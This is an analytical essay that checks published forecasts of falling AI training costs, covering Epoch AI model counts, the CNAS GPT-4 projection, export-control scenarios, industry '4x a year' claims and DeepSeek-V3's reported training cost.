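Nobody seems to have counted the developers directly. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, said that working out which organisations could build such models would be useful but was beyond their scope. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI counted models above 10²³ FLOP instead:

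| Count as of | Confirmed models | Possible further models |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 32 | not given |
| April 2024 | 81 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 94 |

The first and last rows come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which counted 127 models two months after the forecast's deadline. By May 2025 the total had reached at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

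Developers released at least 95 models of this size, and perhaps as many as 189, between the end of 2022 and October 2024. Many came from the same few companies; Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable ones by April 2024. Epoch AI does not give the average number of models per developer, but if it was two to four, 24 to 95 developers released them, about ten of whom Cottier had already counted. In that case, the forecast of 20 newcomers was about right or somewhat low, and the forecast of 100 was too high. A lack of talent or interest did hold many organisations back, though less than Cottier's correction implied.

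The definitions differ in ways that partly cancel out. Epoch AI counts models for images, games and biology, although 74 of its 81 models in April 2024 worked with language. It also counts language models without a dense design, which Cottier left out, but it can miss models that companies never announced. Both use a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which is a third of GPT-3's compute but almost exactly the amount needed to match GPT-3 under the Chinchilla scaling law. A developer that used its compute inefficiently could pass the threshold and still fall short of GPT-3.

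Cottier's finding about actor classes held up better than either number. Rahman and colleagues report that of the 81 models in April 2024, companies alone developed 71, companies with universities 6, universities alone 2, and government institutions 2. Even the last four may fit the finding, because models are classified by who developed them, not who paid for the chips, so a sponsored project like GLM-130B could count as purely academic. But Rahman and colleagues estimate that a training run at the threshold costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a well-funded university could pay.

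So few universities trained a model at GPT-3's level probably in part because they no longer needed to. Anyone could download 38 of the 81 models. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the study, Cottier expected models at this level to spread faster from 2022 onward. They did, but much of the spread was through downloads.

### How fast the price fell

The annual cost factor is less certain for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, mainly because OpenAI never published what the original training cost. The best-known alternative to Cottier's $12 million is Chuan Li's estimate of $4.6 million, from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda soon after GPT-3 came out. Li assumed that a V100 chip would perform 28 trillion operations a second, so that training would take one chip 355 years, and multiplied that time by the lowest rental price available, $1.50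 an hour with a three-year commitment.

Li assumed a speed of 22% of the V100's rated capacity, very close to the 21% that Cottier later cited for OpenAI, so the two estimates must differ mostly in the hourly price of a chip. At 21% of capacity, $12 million works out at about $3.60 an hour, more than twice Li's price. Li's figure is best read as a low estimate for a customer with a long contract.

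The table shows the annual cost factor from May 2020 for each starting price and three later prices:

| Later price | From $4.6 million | From $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022: $1.7 million | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| MosaicML's offer, September 2022: $450,000 | 2.7x | 4.1x |
| MPT-30B, June 2023: $700,000 | 1.8x | 2.5x |

The choice of starting price matters far more here than in a forecast, because the rate must be calculated from two prices only a few years apart. Changing the starting price moves the rate from 1.6x to 2.7x a year when OPT-175B is the end point. Cottier's own interval for GPT-3 is consistent with rates from 1.7x to 4.4x. Any single rate based on GPT-3 prices, such as the one quoted by the investment firm ARK Invest, is a choice from this range.

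MPT-30B is the best end point, because MosaicML trained it and tested it against GPT-3. It gives a rate of 1.8x to 2.5x a year. The upper figure equals the rate for GPT-2 from 2019 to January 2026, and both rates are well below the 3.7x that the central estimates of hardware and algorithmic progress imply. The highest entry, 4.1x, deserves less weight because it compares a fairly high estimate of what OpenAI paid with an advertised price for a model that MosaicML had not finished training. The OPT-175B entry also deserves less weight, because although the run was real, the model probably fell short of GPT-3.

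## The 2024 CNAS projection for GPT-4 and its successors

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 records suggest that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.5 a year. The most explicit published projection for GPT-4 assumes a faster fall. In March 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) started from a training cost of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 and projected that an equally capable model would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026, which is within a university's budget. Both dates have now passed, so both figures can be checked against the cost of models trained since then.

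### From $50 million to $250,000

Scharre's projection needs only three inputs:

| Input | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPT-4's final training run in 2022 | $50 million | $30–90 million (90%) |
| Hardware price-performance doubles every | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.91 years (95%) |
| Algorithmic halving time | 8.4 months | 5.3–13 months (95%) |

At these central rates, the cost halves about 1.9 times a year, so it falls by a factor of 3.7 annually. It falls from $50 million to $3.6 million after two years, a factor of 14, and to $254,000 after four, a factor of about 197. Scharre rounds these results to $4 million and $250,000. All the amounts are in 2022 dollars, so a buyer in 2026 would pay somewhat more in current money.

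In the study's summary, which is probably the part most policymakers read, Scharre writes that the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of roughly 1,000 within five years. The study's rates give a factor of about 740 in five years, and reaching 1,000 takes nearly three months longer. The rounding makes little difference to projected dates, but a reader who calculates the annual rate from the summary would get a cost factor of 4.0 instead of 3.7.

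### How uncertain the 2026 figure is

If both rates are at the fast end of their intervals, the cost halves 2.9 times a year and a GPT-4-level model costs about $17,000 to train in 2026, which is close to what an individual could pay. If both are at the slow end, the cost halves 1.3 times a year and the model costs about $1.5 million, which is too much for a university.

Scharre's own range is narrower, because two independent errors are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. The study combines them with a standard formula for error propagation:

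σ_z = √(σ_x² + σ_y²)

Here σ_x and σ_y are the errors in the two rates, and σ_z is the error in their sum. This gives 1.4 to 2.8 halvings a year and a 2026 cost of about $24,000 to $1.1 million.

Even this range is probably too narrow. Scharre took the algorithmic halving time from Ho and colleagues before they had published their paper, and the published interval is wider, at 4.5 to 14.3 months. With that interval, the same formula gives a 2026 range of about $8,000 to $1.4 million.

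The starting cost matters much less. At the central rates, the range of $30 million to $90 million for training GPT-4 falls to roughly $150,000 to $460,000 in 2026. The width of that range moves any date by about five months in either direction.

The record of older models suggests that training costs will fall at a rate towards the slow end of the range. If GPT-4's cost fell 2.5x a year, as GPT-2's did, training a GPT-4-level model would cost about $1.3 million in 2026, five times Scharre's central figure.

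### When smaller budgets become enough

Scharre did not calculate when a university or an individual could afford to train a GPT-4-level model. The waits below come from extending the same trend line. The fast and slow columns use the study's error formula with its original intervals.

| Budget | Fast | Central | Slow | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.1 years | 2025 |
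| $100,000 | 3.3 years | 4.7 years | 6.5 years | 2026–27 |
| $10,000 | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 8.9 years | about 2028 |
| $1,000 | 5.7 years | 8.2 years | 11.3 years | about 2030 |

The dates in the last column are counted from the start of 2022. Scharre gives only the year for GPT-4's training, and other dates in the study fit a late-2022 start better, which would make every date in the column most of a year later.

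In the central projection, GPT-4-level training comes within a university's budget around 2025 and an individual's around 2028. Chan and colleagues, who started from $100 million and did not account for hardware getting cheaper, projected that the cost would fall to $1,000 in 2035, about five years later than the central projection. The dates are less certain for smaller budgets because an error in the rate of cost decline adds up with each halving. The fast and slow columns differ by about two years at $1 million and by more than five and a half years at $1,000.

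The $1,000 date also depends most on the algorithmic trend extending to small training runs. The projection assumes that, by then, better methods alone will have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 by a factor of more than 3,000, to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### The same compute or the same capability

For a government that regulates AI by training compute, the relevant cost is that of a fixed amount of compute, which follows a different curve from the cost of a fixed level of capability. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Scharre projected that the first training run of this size would happen in early 2024 and cost $155 million.

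Only cheaper hardware can lower the price of a fixed number of operations. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $30 million in 2029, a fifth of the original price. The cost of matching what such a run achieved in 2024 falls much faster, because better methods also reduce the number of operations needed. It is around $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028. At these rates, a university with $1 million could match the 2024 model by late 2027 but could not afford 10²⁶ operations until about 2039.

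The threshold therefore gradually stops covering the capability it first covered. By 2028, a developer needs only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the 2024 model, far below the reporting level. Scharre says regulators might have to lower the threshold to keep up with better methods if models of that strength turned out to be dangerous. To cover only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it.

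There is also a case for keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Scharre expected frontier models to use 10²⁸ FLOP by the late 2020s. Methods would then have to improve for about five more years before anyone could match those models with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a fixed threshold would cover attempts to copy them during that time. It would also affect few developers, since a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost tens of millions of dollars throughout the 2020s.

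### Later frontier models

GPT-4's successors cost more to train at the outset. The compute used to train the largest models had been doubling every 7.0 months, or 1.71 doublings a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for 0.48 of those yearly doublings, so higher spending must account for the other 1.24. Scharre therefore projects that the cost of a frontier training run will double every 9.7 months, rising from $50 million in 2022 to $1.5 billion in 2026 and about $50 billion in 2030.

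The cost of training each of these models then falls by the same factor of 3.7 a year. The table follows Scharre's method, but the last column and most of the later costs for the 2022, 2024 and 2030 models are additions to the published figures.

| Frontier model of | Cost when new | Three years later | Five years later | Falls to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | $1 million | $70,000 | 2025 |
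| 2024 | $280 million | $5 million | $380,000 | 2028 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30 million | $2 million | 2031 |
| 2028 | $9 billion | $160 million | $10 million | 2034 |
| 2030 | $50 billion | $900 million | $65 million | 2038 |

Only the richest companies and states could afford to train a $1.5 billion model, but a mid-size firm could train an equivalent within about three years. A university's wait grows with each generation, from three years for the 2022 model to more than five for the 2026 model and more than eight for the 2030 model.

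Scharre doubted that spending could keep rising at this pace. He assumed that large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if they expected a sufficient return, and that only major governments could spend more. In an alternative projection, the doubling time for cost grows by an arbitrary 1.5 months each year. A frontier run in 2030 then costs about $4 billion, and the cost of training an equivalent model falls to $1 million around 2036, two years earlier than in the table. But developers would have spent less on the original, so the model that universities could match by then would also be weaker.

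The projection starts from GPT-4, which used about ten times as much compute as the typical large model of its time, so it describes the most expensive model of each year. Smaller actors could afford to train a typical large model sooner.

Being able to train a model from scratch may matter less as prices fall, because once one organisation trains and publishes a model, others can download it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, cost $600,000 to train. Scharre argues that the more organisations can afford to train a model, the more likely one of them is to publish an equivalent. Downloadable equivalents appeared 35 months after DeepMind's AlphaFold, 14 months after GPT-3 and about seven months after GPT-3.5. For individuals, the important date may therefore be when the first organisation willing to publish can afford the training run, years before they could afford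 it themselves.

### Actors cut off from new chips

The projection assumes every buyer can get the latest chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Officials said they expected to keep the performance limit fixed while chips outside China continued to improve. Scharre asked what would happen if these controls worked perfectly.

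In this scenario, an actor is stuck with the hardware of 2020, the year Nvidia released its A100 chip, but can still use every new algorithm. It makes up for the older chips by buying more of them or running them for longer. Compared with a buyer who has the latest hardware, it pays more by a factor of

2^((t − 2020) / 2.1)

where t is the year. The penalty is about 2 in 2022, nearly 4 in 2024 and 10 in 2027. A frontier model that costs others $280 million in 2024 would cost this actor about $1 billion, and the $1.5 billion model of 2026 would cost it more than $10 billion. It can't keep up with the frontier for long.

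An actor without new chips can still catch up with any particular model, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train it. At the central rates, algorithms account for three quarters of the halvings, so this actor needs four years to get the saving that others get in three.

Scharre concludes that such actors would be only two to three years behind the frontier. A short calculation supports this. To train a model for what the leader originally paid, the actor has to wait until better methods have cancelled out the hardware penalty. With a halving time of 0.7 years, that takes

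0.7 × (t − 2020) / 2.1 = (t − 2020) / 3 years

The delay is two years for a frontier model of 2026 and three for one of 2029. It grows by four months each year, so "two to three years" applies only to the late 2020s. The delay also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the halving time is 13 months, the slow end of Scharre's interval, the delay for the 2026 model is about three years instead of two.

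Some of the study's costs for this scenario are too low. Scharre projects that the restricted actor's cost of training the 2026 model will fall from over $10 billion to $50 million by 2030, and that the cost for the 2028 model will fall from $120 billion to $600 million by 2032. Both fall by a factor of about 200 in four years, which requires cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Better algorithms alone would reduce the costs by a factor of 52, to about $200 million and $2.3 billion. The study is also inconsistent about when the cut-off begins. The text gives 2020 and the chart captions give 2022, but the stated penalties fit only 2020.

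With these corrections, an actor without new chips could train a GPT-4-level model for $1 million about 4.6 years after the starting date, compared with 3.0 years for everyone else. For $10,000, the waits are 9.3 and 6.5 years. Export controls would delay a poor buyer more than a rich one, because they slow each halving of the cost and the poor buyer needs more halvings.

The penalty is an upper limit in one respect, because real controls don't completely block access to advanced chips. Scharre mentions smuggling, access through cloud companies, and China's own progress in making chips. Nvidia had also sold Chinese firms about 100,000 chips designed to comply with the first version of the rules. But the scenario also understates the difficulty of relying on old chips. Training on a very large number of them is a hard engineering problem that money alone does not solve, and longer runs slow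 down research.

The most important assumption is continued access to better algorithms. Leading companies could keep theirs secret, and a restricted actor would then have to find its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the operations and hardware used to develop each one. Among innovations that needed significant resources, these requirements doubled every year. An actor with a fixed stock of old chips would therefore find the most compute-intensive research increasingly difficult. But Barnett does not expect a cap on compute alone to stop such innovation, which gives Scharre's scenario some support.

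### What could slow the fall

Scharre extrapolates all these figures from current trends and says they are not predictions. He assumes no sudden jumps or halts in spending, hardware or algorithms, and acknowledges that many of his assumptions may be wrong.

Hardware may stop improving as transistors approach the size of a single atom. Scharre cites an estimate that this will happen to GPUs between 2027 and 2035, but the cost projections for past frontier models do not include it. If hardware gains ended abruptly at the start of 2027, the delay would be only about half a year for a $10,000 GPT-4 training run and about one year for a $1,000 run. Delays would be longer for later frontier models because their training costs have further to fall.

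A slowdown in algorithmic progress would have a larger effect, and Scharre gives two reasons to expect one. The first is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to withhold details of their best models, so their improvements might not reach anyone else. Outsiders can still develop methods on smaller models, and some secrets leak, but progress outside these companies could still be slower. The second is that fast algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute, because researchers with more chips can test more ideas. If spending levelled off, the halving time might lengthen. Scharre also considers the opposite possibility, that researchers who could no longer buy more compute would put more effort into algorithms.

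The projection also leaves out a barrier besides money, which is the need for engineers who can run many chips together. Leaked information suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens with some 25,000 GPUs. A smaller actor with better methods needs fewer tokens and GPUs, but it still needs these engineers. Scharre thinks that a lack of them, and not cost alone, probably keeps many actors from competing with the top companies.

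### The same reasoning for an AI scientist

*How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* (Choussat, 2025), a November post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to an AI system that can do the work of an expert scientist. GPT-4's starting cost is known to within a factor of about three, but the projection for the AI scientist has to start from an assumed amount of training compute. The post uses 10³⁵ FLOP, nearly five billion times the estimate for GPT-4.

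The number comes from a method that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They reason that if an expert judge must read a very long text before telling a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be about as competent as the human. How long the judge needs depends on how far the model's loss L is above E, the lowest loss possible. To be 90% sure, an ideal judge needs about 1.76 / (L − E) tokens on average, and a human judge is slower by some factor S. The required length k is therefore

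k = 1.76 × S / (L − E)

The post takes its median assumptions from Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool based on this method. The medians are about 21,000 tokens for k, several times the length of a typical scientific paper, and 53 for S. Together they require a loss only 0.0044 above the minimum. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the model that reaches this loss with the least compute has about 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters and is trained on about 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens of text, hundreds of thousands of times as much as GPT-4 reportedly used. Training it takes 1.1 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

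In this law, the required compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of k, so making the text ten times longer multiplies the requirement by about three million. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k, based on a poll of its own staff. With everything else fixed, that interval corresponds to about 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu offer the method as a way to find an upper limit, so 10³⁵ FLOP is not meant as a best guess either. A system can be competent without resembling a human. For example, a program can play Go superbly in a style no one would mistake for a person's. Epoch AI therefore moves its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. This turns 10³⁵ into about 10³². *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post that introduced the approach, gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.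 Choussat's assumption is at the top of that range.

The table uses Scharre's rates to show how much this choice matters. It starts from GPT-4's cost per operation in 2022 and gives the year in which each amount of compute, measured with 2022 algorithms, falls to a given price.

| Compute needed | $1 billion | $1 million | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2036 | 2041 | 2045 |
| 10³² FLOP | 2031 | 2036 | 2040 |
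| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2027 | 2033 | 2036 |

Every date differs by almost nine years between the top and bottom rows. Because 10³⁵ is an upper limit, the top row is better read as the latest dates these rates allow than as a central forecast.

These dates would be later only if the rates of improvement did not hold. Epoch AI's own tool includes one way that could happen, a limit on the total gain from better algorithms, with a median of about 160,000 times. The limit does not affect the dates for GPT-4, because even the $1,000 run needs a gain of only a few thousand times. But bringing a 10³⁵ FLOP system down to $1 million by 2041 takes a gain of more than 300 million times. If algorithmic progress stopped at the median limit and only hardware continued to improve, the price would not fall to $1 billion until about 2044 or to $1 million until about 2065.

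A reader of Choussat's post raised another objection, which does not depend on these numbers. Whoever first had such a system could use it to sabotage other countries' attempts to build one, so the technology might not spread even after others could afford it.

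## Industry claims that training costs fall fourfold a year

Scharre's central rate of 3.7x a year is close to the 4x that people in the AI industry often quote. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a well-known estimate of 4x, and the investment firm ARK Invest published the same rate. Amodei called his number a guess, and ARK's estimates have ranged from 3.3x to 10x since 2020. Sam Altman's larger figure, a tenfold fall each year, is for the price of using a model, not the cost of training one.

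### What the 4x includes

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes progress as a shift in the curve that links training cost to ability. A "compute multiplier" of 2 means that a developer can spend $5 million to reach a test score that used to cost $10 million. He says leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and very occasionally about 10x. Two 2x multipliers in a year, or seven or eight 1.2x multipliers, would combine to about 4x.

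A 2020 paper from Amodei's team put algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year. He writes that progress has probably sped up a lot since then and that the old figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware". He guesses that the rate is now about 4x a year.

The projected dates depend on whether this 4x includes cheaper chips. If it doesn't, a hardware doubling time of 2.1 years means total training costs would fall 5.6x a year. The wording allows that reading, because "the number" could mean the algorithmic rate alone.

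The rest of the essay, however, indicates that the 4x is most likely the full annual cost factor, including hardware improvements. Amodei lists new generations of hardware among the things that shift the curve, and he gives the 4x right after saying that the older figure omitted hardware. He later calls it the historical trend of the "cost curve decrease" and applies it to total training costs without adjusting separately for chips. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he again spoke of a 4x "cost decrease per year". A forecaster who multiplied the 4x by a hardware trend would therefore probably count hardware improvements twice.

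On this reading, Amodei's guess agrees well with published research. In Epoch AI's newer hardware series, performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year, which leaves 2.7x a year for better methods, the same as the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. The match is not independent confirmation, because Amodei links to another estimate beside his own and may have had such research in mind.

ARK reaches the same total with a different split. In *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright's Law's Cost Curve, & More* (Korus, 2025), an issue of ARK's newsletter, Frank Downing writes that training costs fall 75% a year, or fourfold. He attributes about half of the decline to hardware and half to software, or 2x a year each. Anyone who can't buy new chips gets only the software gains, so a hundredfold fall in cost takes them 6.6 years at ARK's 2x and 4.6 years at 2.7x.

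### How Amodei applied the rate to DeepSeek

Amodei wrote the essay after cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken technology stocks. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes one of them, DeepSeek-V3, as a GPT-4-level model with a reported training cost of $5.6 million. Amodei argued that this price was consistent with the existing decline in training costs.

Amodei reasoned that if training costs fell fourfold a year, a model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which US companies had developed up to a year earlier, should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be weaker than those models by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so even with unchanged methods it should have cost half as much. Multiplying 4 by 2, he concluded that a training cost 8 times lower would be "on trend".

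Only the factor of 4 comes from the passage of time, so the 8x is not an annual rate. If that factor were 3 instead of 4, the result would be 6x. The calculation isn't evidence for the 4x, because the 4x is one of its inputs. The only training cost Amodei gives for a US model is "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is too vague to test the rate.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. If training costs normally fall fast, DeepSeek's low cost looks ordinary, which supports his view that the existing controls had not failed. But he knows what Anthropic pays to train its models and how quickly its methods improve, so his guess is better informed than an outsider's. His guess reflects the experience of a leading company, including improvements it keeps to itself.

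### The measurements behind the rates

Amodei cites only one measured rate of progress in training, the 1.68x. It matches Hernandez and Brown's *AI and Efficiency* (2020), which found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed score on ImageNet had halved every 16 months since 2012. That is a factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.68x, a year. The figure is for a different kind of model and measures operations, not dollars.

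ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020) reported that the cost of the same kind of task, training an image classifier on rented machines, fell 10x a year, from about $1,000 in 2017 to about $10 in 2019. ARK expected it to reach $1 by the end of 2020, but Pilz and colleagues' figure for a similar task was still $5 in 2021. ARK had extrapolated from two years of results on a public benchmark, and a short burst of improvement, like the one that brought GPT-2 down to $73, can easily be mistaken for a lasting trend.

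By January 2023, ARK had moved to language models and claimed a slower fall in costs. ARK Invest's annual research report, *Big Ideas 2023* (2023), says that training costs fall 70% a year, which is a factor of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3x. As evidence, ARK says the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022.

ARK cites only its own research for these prices. The first equals Li's estimate and the second equals the price MosaicML advertised, so neither is the recorded cost of a finished training run.

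The calculation also overstates how fast costs fell. A fall from $4.6 million to $450,000 is a factor of 10.2, or 3.2x a year over two years. But the two prices are 28 months apart, which lowers the rate to 2.7x a year, and using the finished MPT-30B as the endpoint lowers it to 1.8x. A higher estimate of GPT-3's original cost would raise all these rates, but ARK did not use one.

ARK's hardware figures have a similar weakness. ARK Invest (2022) estimated that the cost of computing had fallen 48% a year since 2014, a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia's prices are not public, so ARK used estimates. Much of the fall comes from the last chip in the series, the H100, which ARK rates at 15 times the performance of the A100 from two years before. But the peak speed ARK lists for the H100 is only 6.4 times the A100's, and part of that gain comes from a switch to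 less precise arithmetic. Without the H100, ARK's numbers give a factor of 1.6 a year.

### ARK's forecasts for 2030

ARK bases its forecasts on Wright's law, an observation from 1920s aircraft manufacturing that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. For AI chips, ARK put the fall at 37.5% per doubling. Computing power equal to that of Nvidia's K80 chip cost about $11,000 in 2014 and $59 in 2022, and ARK forecast that it would cost 5 cents in 2030. That is a further fall of about 1,200 times, or 2.4x a year. At 37.5% per doubling, total production would have to double about 15 more times in those eight years.

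In its 2023 report, ARK forecast the cost of training a hypothetical model with 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 720 times as much training text. It projected that the cost would fall from $17 billion to $600,000 by 2030, a 28,000-fold drop, or about 3.6x a year over eight years.

ARK's forecast, published before GPT-4 came out, imagines a model that needs about 41,000 times GPT-3's training compute, or 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is some 600 times the estimate for GPT-4. If a run of that size cost $600,000 in 2030, a run of GPT-4's size would cost about $1,000. An individual could then afford to repeat GPT-4's training, even if it still took as many operations as the original.

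This is implausible even by ARK's own figures. The number of parameters and the amount of training text roughly determine the number of operations, so if both are fixed, nearly all of the saving has to come from cheaper computation. ARK's hardware forecast accounts for a factor of 1,200, which leaves a factor of 24 unexplained. Using more of the chips' capacity might account for a factor of 2, since MosaicML was already using 46% of it, and designs that use only some of their parameters for each token could reduce the cost further.

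The likely cause is that ARK took the rate at which costs fall for a fixed level of performance and applied it to a model of fixed size. Its starting price of $17 billion equals GPT-3's $4.6 million cost, cut by 70% twice and multiplied by 41,000. But the 70% rate came partly from MosaicML's smaller recipe, which needed about a third of GPT-3's operations. A developer training a model with a fixed number of parameters and tokens can't use that saving.

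According to the notes to ARK Invest's podcast *FYI*, the firm expected the 70% rate to continue through 2030, when training a GPT-3-level model would cost about $30. A year later, ARK expected training costs to have fallen more than 40,000-fold by 2030, a drop that would take 7.6 years at fourfold a year.

The firm still used the 75% rate in March 2026, according to ForkLog, a news site. The firm's founder, Cathie Wood, repeated it that May on a panel whose transcript appears in Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026). The writer Sebastian Mallaby had objected that costs could hardly be falling when investment in AI was "off the charts". Wood replied that AI costs drop 54% with each cumulative doubling. Both can be right, because total spending can rise while the price of a fixed amount of progress falls. Amodei says this happens in training, where companies put everything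 they save into smarter models (the performance effect).

Wright's law makes ARK's forecasts depend on that spending. If a 54% fall in cost per doubling and a 75% fall per year describe the same trend, total output has to double about 1.8 times a year. A slump in investment would therefore slow the fall in cost that ARK's method predicts, but it would not change a forecast that simply extends a yearly rate. ARK also has a financial interest in optimism, since it manages funds that invest in the companies it expects to profit from these technologies.

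### Friedberg's 18 months

David Friedberg, an investor and co-host of the All-In podcast, forecast a much faster fall on 16 June 2023. In the transcript extracts on *Market melt-up, IPO update, AI startups overheat, Reddit revolts & more* (2025), he assumes OpenAI had spent $400 million on training GPT-4 and says producing the same model would cost $5 million to $10 million in 18 months. He calls this a 100-fold reduction, but his figures work out to a 40- to 80-fold reduction, or 12- to 19-fold a year.

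Friedberg then gave a looser version, in which $100 million of training would cost $1 million in 18 to 36 months. That means costs would fall between 4.6-fold and 22-fold a year. The slow end is not far from Amodei's guess, so the two versions are very different forecasts.

The $400 million is four times the figure Altman gave for GPT-4 and ten times Cottier and colleagues' estimate for the final run. This error makes the predicted price much easier to reach than the predicted rate of decline. If the true starting cost was $40 million to $100 million, costs need to fall only 4 to 20 times, or 2.5x to 7.4x a year, to reach $5 million to $10 million after 18 months. A GPT-4-level model trained for $5 million at the end of 2024 would match Friedberg's price without showing that costs had fallen anywhere near as fast as he expected.

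He was speaking off the cuff and introduced the numbers with "you could probably assume". All-In describes its hosts as Silicon Valley operators and investors, and the same episode covered overheated funding for AI start-ups, including a first round of more than $100 million for the French company Mistral. A rapid fall in training costs would directly affect whether such companies were worth their price, which could bias an investor's forecast in either direction.

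### The price of using a model

Altman's claim is about the cost of using AI rather than training it. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he writes that the cost "to use a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example is the price per token, which he says dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

That example implies a fall of well over 10x a year. Amodei also started from GPT-4 but found only a tenfold fall in price over the 15 months to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outscored GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks. The result depends on which products one compares. The venture-capital firm a16z compared prices more systematically, by tracking them at a fixed score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It found a 1,000-fold fall in three years, or 10x a year, and a 62-fold fall for GPT-4-level models since March 2023. It warns that developers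 may have trained models on the test questions, which would exaggerate the fall.

The price of using a model can fall much faster than the cost of training one because it depends heavily on the model's size. MPT-30B, for example, needs about a sixth as many operations per token as GPT-3, although training it took 60% as much compute. Sellers can also lower prices by accepting smaller profits. ARK reports the two rates separately. Its figure for the annual fall in the price of use rose from about 86% in 2024 to as much as 95% in 2026, while its figure for training costs stayed at 75%.

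Altman has an interest in the claim as well. OpenAI sells access to its models, and his essay also argues that there is no reason for investment in AI to stop growing. His wording is careful, however, and he does not apply the tenfold rate to training. Doing so would be a mistake, as it would imply that the cost of a GPT-4-level training run falls from $100 million in 2023 to $1,000 in 2028.

### What the rate does to the date

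The table shows how many years it takes for the cost to fall from $100 million in 2023 to three smaller budgets.

| Annual cost factor | Basis | $1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6x | Amodei's 4x, if it excludes hardware | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 4x | Amodei's 4x, if it includes hardware; ARK since 2025 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 3.3x | ARK in 2023 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 2.5x | Cost record of GPT-2 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 12.6 |

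If training costs fall 4x a year, an individual with $1,000 could train a GPT-4-level model in 2031, but if they fall only 2.5x a year, this would not be possible until late 2035. That gap of more than four years is much larger than the one between different readings of Amodei's remark about hardware, which shift the date by a year and a half.

For a university with $1 million, counting from GPT-4's release, the cost would have come within budget in mid-2026 if it fell 4x a year. At 2.5x a year, that would happen in the spring of 2028, less than two years later. At the end of 2026, the cost would be about $500,000 at the faster rate and $3 million at the slower one.

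## What GPT-4-level models have cost since 2024, and who trained them

Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release, until roughly March 2024. No later model has led for even a third as long. By the end of 2024, several developers had trained models that matched GPT-4, and some of them published the resources they used. Their figures provide the first real test of the forecasts for GPT-4.

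### The price of DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented run produced DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
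| Adapting the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as the trade publication Data Center Dynamics points out. The publication also notes that this was not DeepSeek's only training run, and DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and test runs. Under Cottier's 2022 rule, a whole project uses two to five times as much computing as its final run. If that holds here, the project used computing worth $11 million to $28 million.

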